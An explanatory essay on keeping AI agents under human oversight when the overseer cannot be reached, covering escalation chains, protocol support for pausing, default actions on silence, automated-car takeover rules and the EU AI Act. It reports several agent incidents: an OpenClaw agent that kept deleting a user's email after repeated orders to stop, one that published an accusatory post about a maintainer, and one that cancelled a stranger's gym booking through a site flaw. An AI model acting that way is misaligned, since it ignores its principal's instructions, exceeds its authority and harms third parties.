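With three people, halving the chance of the shared failure to 5% would raise the success rate to 89%, slightly more than adding a fourth person would.

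The 0.6 in the right-hand column applies only when nothing has made everyone unreachable. If a team measured 0.6 across all its alerts, including those sent when everyone was unreachable, each person's rate the rest of the time would be 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and three people would reach 87%. Either way, the team can check its records for shared causes. If failures were independent, all three people would miss the same request about 6% of the time. If this happens 16% of the time, something is probably affecting them together.

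The three may be in the same meeting, or may all have muted the same noisy chat channel. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* explains that the company's backup each week is the person who was on call the week before. The backup therefore knows about recent problems, but also works on the same team and probably goes to the same meetings. On a podcast from Google, an engineer remembers having three minutes to respond to alerts in a new building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi, which would have affected every colleague in it.

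The alerting service can fail too. Pingoru's *Delays to Escalations and Responder notifications* (2026) records a 45-minute incident at PagerDuty on 10 June. If a delay that long had held up the shop's request at 2:12, the first alert would have arrived at 2:57.

Retrying helps less than it would if each attempt failed independently, because three calls to one muted phone all fail for the same reason. PagerDuty tells its on-call staff to set their phones to let its calls and texts through "Do Not Disturb". The shop could also reduce shared failures by choosing a backup from another team and sending the second alert through a different company's service.

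If 60% of answers are sound, as in the earlier example, a chain that gets an answer 84% of the time produces a sound decision about half the time, compared with a third of the time for a single notification.

### How agent software represents waiting

The program that runs an agent can hold a connection open until an answer comes, or save its place and stop. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, replaced open connections with a method for pausing and resuming. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026) explain in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* that a user might take days or months to answer, or never answer. Under the old method, the same server had to keep the tool in memory all that time.

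The new method has four steps:

1. The application asks a tool to do something, such as merge the accounts.
2. The tool returns the result "input_required", with its question and, if necessary, some saved state.
3. The application puts the question to the user.
4. The application sends the original call again, together with the answer and the saved state.

Any copy of the server can then finish the job, because everything it needs is in the new call. But the tool might repeat something it did before it asked. For example, a tool that charged a card and then asked for the delivery address could charge the card twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP doesn't directly enforce protection against this. The usual remedy is to give every action its own number and skip any action whose number the system has already processed.

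Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs. A task's status is "working", "input_required", "completed", "cancelled" or "failed", and the application checks it at intervals. A task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. The limit runs from when the task is created, not from when the question is asked. With the one-hour limit in the documentation's example, a job that began shortly after noon could expire before the merge came up at 2:10, unless the server extended the limit.

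Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that pass work to each other, has a similar design. In version 1.0, each task has an ID, a state and a history, according to an August guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* classifies "input required" as an interrupted state, and "completed" and "failed" as final states.

An "input required" status looks the same whether the engineer is reading the question, has muted her phone or has left the company. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) defined three responses to a question: accept, decline and cancel (the user dismissed the question without choosing). It had no response for a question that nobody saw. If an application reported a timeout as "cancel", the record would look as if someone had seen the question and closed it. Application developers still have to add retries, a backup contact and a rule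 for what happens when nobody answers.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes standard rules for these missing parts. HEM puts a separate program between the agent and whatever the agent can change. When a policy requires human judgement, or the agent declares that it is too uncertain to continue, this program puts the session into a state called HEM_PENDING. In this state, the program rejects every change the agent attempts, including those the policy would normally allow, but the agent may still read data and plan.

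The program sends the request to the first person in a *designation chain*, an ordered list of people with the authority to decide. If delivery fails, it tries the next person immediately. If someone receives the request but doesn't decide within a set time (at least 60 seconds), the program must notify the next person within 30 seconds. People can approve the action, approve it with conditions, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. They can also pay for more computing resources if the agent has run out.

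The designer has to choose in advance what happens when a person doesn't respond in time. The designer can choose automatic approval, but HEM forbids it for actions the designer has marked as high-value and for requests that a policy sent to a human. If no one in the chain responds in time, the program must either suspend the work or end the session.

HEM logs the sending, the delivery and the decision as separate events, so nobody can mistake a delivery receipt for an answer. However, it has no ordinary acknowledgement. The closest equivalent is asking for more time, which each person can do once, for no longer than the original limit. With a five-minute limit, the engineer would have at most ten minutes, but she needs 11 to understand the merge and decide, so the program would alert her colleague while she was still working. A designer could set the limit at 15 minutes, but then the program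 would also wait 15 minutes for people who aren't there. A separate acknowledgement avoids this choice, because the program can keep the time limit for responding short and give anyone who responds longer to decide.

The freeze also creates a security risk, because anyone who can trigger a request can stop the work. Sato requires limits on how often an agent can trigger one.

HEM is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Sato submitted this working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In June, the draft's page listed no stream for publication as a standard. The September version expires on 5 March 2027. The text is still unsettled. One version lost several sections, including the rules on timeouts, and Sato restored them in the next.

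### What silence should mean

Someone has to decide in advance what the agent does if no answer comes. The best choice depends on whether harm grows while the agent waits. In the database case, it doesn't grow until the slot closes.

In another case at the same shop, the agent discovers at 2:10 that an update it installed is charging some customers twice, which costs the shop $30 a minute. It has written a repair, but the repair has a one in ten chance of taking down the whole checkout, which would cost $5,000. It could instead restore the previous version, which would stop the double charges but lose $50 in sales from a new feature. The engineer will be free at 3:00.

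The table gives the expected cost of each default if she doesn't answer before then.

| Default | What the agent does | Database merge | Double charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drops the proposed action and closes the request | $500 | $1,500 |
| Hold | Stops work and keeps the request open | $505 | $1,505 |
| Continue reversible work | Keeps the request open and does other work that it can undo | $500 | $1,500 |
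| Undo | Reverses its own earlier changes | $512 | $50 |
| Hand to another reviewer | Asks a colleague, and leaves things as they are if he doesn't answer | $460 | $938 |
| Proceed | Takes the proposed action | $1,000 | $500 |

These figures use the earlier assumptions that a missed slot costs $500, the merge carries an expected loss of $1,000 and an idle agent costs 10 cents a minute. Undoing the database work wastes about two hours of the agent's time, or $12. The colleague costs $20 to interrupt and answers 60% of the time. Of his answers, 60% are sound and the rest are careless approvals. For the merge, this gives

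$20 + 0.6 × 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $500 = $460

For the double charging, suppose he takes ten minutes to answer, during which the shop loses $300, and that his sound answer is to restore the previous version:

$20 + 0.6 × ($300 + 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $50) + 0.4 × $1,500 = $938

For the merge, proceeding would be better than leaving the accounts alone only if the chance of deleting needed accounts were below 5%. Handing the request to a colleague is only slightly better than leaving the accounts alone, and it becomes worse if fewer than about 53% of the colleague's answers are sound. A backup who doesn't know the customers could easily fall below that.

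The ranking of the options changes when harm grows. Holding costs three times as much as risking the repair, even though it sounds cautious. Restoring the previous version costs much less than either, and becomes cheaper than waiting within two minutes. The agent should therefore restore it first and contact people afterwards, if somebody has given it permission in advance. HEM would prevent this if it protected the checkout, because its ban on changes during a pending request also covers changes that would limit the damage.

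Refusal is sometimes a sensible default when nobody responds. Sill's *Human in the loop* describes a payment system that holds a doubtful transaction for a human reviewer and rejects it if nobody responds in time. A buyer can usually try again after a rejected payment, whereas a wrong payment may be hard to recover. But the same rule would be bad for a payment that keeps a service running.

Refusing and holding have almost the same figures in the table, but refusing closes the request, so an answer after the deadline has no effect. If the agent holds the request instead, the engineer can still approve the merge the next morning, by which time the data may have changed.

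### Waiting safely

A *safe holding state* is a condition in which the agent can wait without harm increasing. The merge has one as long as the agent stops before it deletes anything. At that point the new tables work and no accounts have changed, so the evening's orders can come in as usual. If the agent stopped halfway through the 900 pairs, it might leave some orders attached to accounts that no longer exist. If it locked the customer records while it waited, nobody could place an order. An agent should therefore ask before it starts a series of steps that it can't safely interrupt, and release anything that other people or programs need while it waits.

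In the double-charging case, the agent can't safely wait at first, but it can make waiting safe by restoring the previous version, much as some automated cars stop when the driver doesn't take over.

The saved state also has to survive a crash, and somebody has to decide how long to keep it. Roth and colleagues point out that deleting it early saves storage but gives users less time to respond. Any temporary permission to delete accounts should expire sooner than the saved state, since the agent doesn't need it while it waits.

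Even perfectly saved state goes out of date. The 900 pairs contain 1,800 accounts. Suppose each account has a one in 10,000 chance of changing in any hour, because a customer moves house or places an order. The chance that at least one has changed since 2:10 is about 14% by 3:00 and about 97% by 9:00 the next morning. If the engineer approved the original request then, her approval would almost certainly cover at least one record that she hasn't seen in its current form.

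The agent can deal with this by saving a fingerprint of each pair, a short code that changes if the data does. When the approval arrives, it compares the fingerprints, merges the approved pairs that haven't changed and asks again about the rest. The approval can also expire. HEM lets a person approve an action on condition that it starts within a certain time, and rejects decisions that arrive after the request has closed.

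The list of people can also go out of date. PagerDuty saves a copy of the escalation policy when an incident begins and uses that copy until the incident ends. If the shop replaced the third person in the chain at 2:15, the request from 2:12 would still go to the original person unless the shop reassigned it to the updated policy.

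## Whether oversight holds when the overseer cannot be reached

Retries and backups make it more likely that somebody answers an agent, but they can't make it certain. A company that promises human oversight usually seems to be promising more than a good chance. The case against such a promise has four steps:

1. A guarantee that a human can intervene holds only if the human's answer can arrive before the response deadline.
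2. An answer takes the human's attention.
3. People are often on a call, in a private app, talking to someone or asleep, and the agent has no access to their attention then.
4. So at those times no answer can arrive before the deadline, and the guarantee fails.

### Testing the premises

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "intervene" means. A company might promise that an agent won't take certain actions unless a person agrees, which we can call an *approval guarantee*. Or it might promise that a person can step in when something goes wrong, a *rescue guarantee*.

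A company can keep an approval guarantee even when nobody answers. If the engineer sleeps through a request to delete customer accounts and the agent leaves the accounts alone, the company has kept its promise. But a rescue guarantee depends on someone answering. If the shop's faulty update is charging customers twice, costing the shop $30 a minute, and the engineer sleeps for eight hours, the shop loses $14,400 before she hears about it. The argument therefore works against promises of rescue, where harm grows during the wait, but is much weaker where the agent can safely wait.

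Premise 2 is true of answers that people give at the time, but the engineer can also settle some questions in advance, such as which accounts count as duplicates. This works only for questions that somebody foresaw. The premise also understates the problem, because a person can say yes with almost no attention to the question, which is a weak form of intervention.

Premise 3 is too strong. A muted phone can still ring for calls its owner has allowed, people check silenced phones anyway, and on-call engineers agree to let alerts wake them. The agent can usually reach the person, but slowly and unreliably. Whether oversight holds depends on how long the person is away compared with how long the agent can wait.

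Suppose the engineer sees nothing while she is away, and then needs 12 minutes to understand the request, decide and return her answer, as in the worked example. If a request comes up at a random moment during her absence, these are the chances that her answer is too late:

| Time before the deadline | She is in a one-hour meeting | She is asleep for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 99% |
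| 50 minutes | 37% | 92% |
| 5 hours | 0% | 40% |
| 10 hours | 0% | 0% |

So step 4 follows only when the overseer's absence lasts past the deadline. A designer can often extend the deadline by having the agent ask earlier or wait in a safe state, and a company can shorten the absence by making a second person responsible. A one-person business that runs an agent on a live system all night can do neither very well, so it has no guarantee of rescue for about a third of each day.

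### When contact failed

In the best-known case of failed contact, a person couldn't reach her agent. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions by chat message. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

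At 6:00 p.m., a Meta AI director asked an OpenClaw agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept clearing out old mail. She ran to the computer and shut down every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. She may have been able to recover some of them, since one of the agent's commands mentioned moving mail to the trash.

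Yue was awake, holding her phone and watching the agent work, so the four-step argument doesn't explain what went wrong. The agent never asked for her approval, and her orders to stop had no effect. Her instruction to confirm first existed only in the conversation, where the software could lose it, and her orders to stop went to the same agent that was doing the deleting. If the mail program had refused deletions without her confirmation, losing the instruction would have done no damage. If she'd had a stop button that shut down the agent's process directly, she wouldn't have had to run to stop it. The argument also needs the premise that the person's answer takes effect when it arrives.

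Sometimes an outsider needs to reach the overseer. The same month, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison notes that some people doubted the agent had acted on its own, since its owner could easily have prompted the post. In either case, Shambaugh didn't know who the owner was, so he could only ask publicly for them to contact him. The owner later did so, anonymously.

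Unanswered requests get less publicity because an agent that waits all night usually does no visible damage. The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews who returned to find a session stuck on a question had lost time but no data.

### How automated cars check on the driver

Carmakers face a similar problem, because an automated car may suddenly need a driver who is watching a film or has fallen asleep. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their own speed on motorway-type roads. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

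The car has to keep checking that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking, conscious head movements or use of the controls, and treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds.

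If a driver stops giving any sign of being available and each step takes as long as the rules allow, the sequence is:

| Time since the last sign | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 seconds | Issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration |
| 49 seconds | Escalates the demand, which must now include vibration |
| 55 seconds | May begin a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on |

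The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start at once after a severe failure. It keeps driving during the wait. It must suspend any film or game on its own screens as soon as it issues the demand. To end the demand, the driver must take hold of the wheel and the car must confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. The driver can still override the car by steering.

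When the driver will be needed at a known point, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h it travels about 361 metres in the ten seconds it waits for a response. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. So if the car doesn't slow down while it waits, it must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit.

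Most drivers in experiments take over well within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average take-over times, for different groups and conditions, from 129 studies. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device such as a phone, and were a second faster when they had already taken over once.

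But the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Liang et al. (2025) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that these drivers also generally take over better. An engineer who learns that she has until 3:00 may likewise reply later than she could have, but with a better answer.

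These figures are weak evidence about drivers who can't be roused. The reported averages leave out people who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from rare extremes, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their results can't establish how much time is safe. The regulation doesn't depend on knowing this, because it requires the car to stop if the driver doesn't respond.

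### Vigilance devices on trains

Trains have long used a simpler check, the dead man's pedal, which brakes the train if the driver's foot comes off it. The pedal detects a driver who falls out of the seat, but not always one who slumps in it. In 2003 a train derailed at Waterfall, near Sydney, killing seven people. The driver had suffered a heart attack, and the weight of his legs had apparently kept the pedal down.

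A vigilance device requires the driver to do something repeatedly. In a common German design, the driver has to release the pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, then a warning sounds, and then the train brakes, all within about five seconds. A driver who has collapsed can't pass this test, but a bored driver can learn to pass it out of habit, so the device shows that someone is conscious and at the controls but not that they are watching the signals.

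### What carries over to agents

Agents could follow the same order as the car, which makes sure the driver is available before it needs them, asks while there is still time to stop, and can stop without them. The shop's agent reached the merge at 2:10 without knowing whether the engineer was free. If it had checked her calendar at noon, it would have seen the meeting.

The rule about motorway exits would also help. An agent should count back from the deadline, allowing for the time it needs to reach a safe state. If the deadline is 3:00 and reversing half-finished work would take ten minutes, it has to stop waiting for the engineer at 2:50.

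Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Drivers can take over in seconds because they already know how to drive and can see the road. The engineer needs several minutes with the data, so being at her desk now doesn't mean she will be free for long enough. A car can nearly always stop, and stopping usually reduces the danger, whereas the shop's double charges would continue if the agent stopped.

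Each car also has its own driver, whereas one engineer may oversee ten agents. She may be available to any one of them, but once she starts on a difficult request from one, she is unavailable to the other nine. A system that checked her availability separately for each agent would count the same free 15 minutes ten times.

### Giving agents more reach

One response to premise 3 is to let agents reach people in more places. An agent might ring through a muted phone, interrupt a video call or ask a colleague to knock on the door. People on call already accept something like this, and it can work well for rare emergencies.

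To choose the right route, though, the agent may need to know where the engineer is and what she is doing, including that she is at the doctor's. Impersonation is another risk. If she has learnt to approve urgent requests within a minute, a fraudster could exploit that by posing as her agent. She could protect herself by giving approvals only in an app that verifies the sender, but that wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the real agent, because the attacker would also control its messages to her phone. Anthropic warns that agents are targets for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tricks a model into harmful actions, often by hiding instructions in material it reads.

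Agents can also misjudge urgency. If ten agents each make one needless emergency call every two working weeks, the engineer overseeing them gets an average of one per working day.

Even if agents are accurate, this response lets software decide what a person attends to. The engineer might reasonably refuse to let it interrupt a funeral or a conversation with her child, whatever the consequences for the shop. The driving regulation is much more limited, since it has the car take back its own screens but not the driver's phone. The engineer could limit an agent in a similar way by deciding which events may interrupt her, and how often, and having software outside the agent enforce her choice.

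### Working only while someone is reachable

An agent could instead do risky work only when a suitable person is available, as the car does. A crude version of this already exists. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for general office work, in February 2026, they ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. Missed tasks ran once the computer woke up or the user opened the app, according to the documentation that Willison quotes. This was probably a technical limitation, but it makes someone more likely to be nearby when the work begins, though the computer can be on while the user is asleep.

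Waiting for an overseer who can't be reached reduces an agent's autonomy. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to take overnight, of which eight are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%. If the eight fall at random and the agent stops at the first one, it will complete only about 110 actions on average. It can get far more done if it leaves the irreversible steps for the morning and carries on with everything that doesn't depend on them. How much this helps depends on the job. For example, an agent that must delete the old database before it can build the new one will still have to wait until morning.

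The harder objection is to monitoring the people who oversee agents. A car tracks the driver's eyes because it must detect whether the driver is available. An employer that applied the same standard to agent oversight could end up tracking its engineers' faces, keyboards and movements all day, and might use the records to judge their work. This seems excessive for finding out whether someone can answer a question.

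A declared shift would be less intrusive. The engineer could tell the system that she is available from 9:00 to 12:00 and confirm it by pressing a button every half hour. If she left at a random moment between presses, the system would treat her as available for another 15 minutes on average. Shorter intervals would reduce this error but add interruptions, and, like a train driver, she might start pressing the button without thinking.

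### Limits set in advance

Designers have managed without a reachable overseer before. Foster gives the example of spacecraft, which follow mission plans with branches for foreseeable problems because communication delays rule out human control. Advance permission to restore the shop's previous software after duplicate charges would work the same way, even at 3:00 a.m.

Limits can also cap the damage from problems that nobody foresaw. If an agent can issue at most $100 of refunds an hour, it can't lose more than $800 in refunds while its overseer sleeps for eight hours. The company can guarantee that maximum without waking anyone.

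Something outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Yue's instruction to her agent was only a request, whereas the software vendor Unless argues for boundaries that the system enforces.

The drawback is that people have to decide before they know the facts. Spacecraft designers can prepare for a known list of situations, but nobody at the shop would think to write a rule about a father and son who share a surname and an address. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that nobody testing an agent before release can list every possible sequence of actions and failures.

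A limit strict enough to cover unforeseen cases will also block a lot of useful work. The shop could ban all deletions, but then the agent could never finish the merge. Automated checks are more flexible because a model can judge each action in context, but Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its trial. Somebody would still need to make the decisions that neither limits nor checks handle well.

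### Reviewing the work afterwards

Nobody has to be reachable overnight for work that people can undo. An engineer can read a report at 9:00, reverse what she doesn't like and tell the agent what to change. Reviewing work afterward may be enough for most of what agents do, because they take few irreversible actions. It also lets her review the work when she has time to think, instead of answering a request in the middle of a meeting.

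Telling the overseer afterwards does not help when the harm is irreversible. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent to a user who was on the waiting list for a gym booking. The agent had found that the gym's website didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, then told the user that they had moved up from fourth to third. By the time the user learned of this, someone else had already lost their place. The gym might have been able to restore it, but only if somebody told the gym before the booking had passed.

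As this case shows, an action that is reversible at first can become irreversible before the review. The engineer can undo a wrong price within a minute, but by morning customers may have bought hundreds of items at that price. When deciding what can wait, a team should ask whether it could still undo the action at the next review.

Reviewers also miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch them by examining an agent's output alone, so someone needs to assess the work while the agent is running. But this takes the attention that reviewing the work afterwards was supposed to save.

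### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent that tidies up a shop's database probably isn't one of them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

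In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. An agent that ignored its overseer's messages, as Yue's did, and could not be stopped any other way would fail this test. But Article 14 doesn't require the system to be able to reach the overseer. It also sets no response time and has no general rule for what should happen when nobody answers.

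Suppose a company leaves an agent rejecting job applications overnight while its only overseer sleeps. The company could argue that Article 14 is about design, and that a person *can* oversee the agent because the stop button works whenever someone presses it. A rejected applicant could reply that nobody was effectively overseeing the agent while it was in use. The applicant's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because a stop button reduces risk only if someone is awake to press it.

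The Act is much stricter about one use, identifying people remotely from their face or other physical features. The organisation using the system generally can't act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, so if neither answers, it generally can't do anything to the person identified.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The law postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the Annex III rules had been due to apply.

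One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. A future standard on human oversight could specify response times or availability checks, as the driving regulation does. Mitchell and colleagues complain that existing AI governance frameworks describe overseers' duties at length but pay little attention to whether people can realistically carry them out.

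### Anthropic's position

Anthropic opposes rules that would make humans approve every action an agent takes, arguing in its February 2026 study of how people use agents that they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather have regulators ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its trial in which people approved most of the dangerous commands supports its doubts about constant approval.

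This argument overlooks one advantage of mandatory approval. If the engineer falls asleep, an agent that needs her approval stops, while one she only monitors carries on. Anthropic's test would cover this case if being in a position to intervene meant being awake and reachable. A regulator who adopted the test would have to state that explicitly. Otherwise, a company could pass by giving its engineer a dashboard and a stop button, even if she was not there to use them.

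Anthropic also estimated in the study that 80% of the roughly one million actions Claude classified came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. People were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

These estimates of human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This suggests that at least a quarter of the actions had no human involvement, although a customer may have reviewed some of them later, outside Anthropic's view.

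A person can also count as being in the loop without being reachable. Claude judged involvement from the text of each conversation, which can't show whether the person is still there. An engineer who gave her agent detailed instructions at 10:00 p.m. and then went to bed could still count as a human in the loop at 3:00 a.m.
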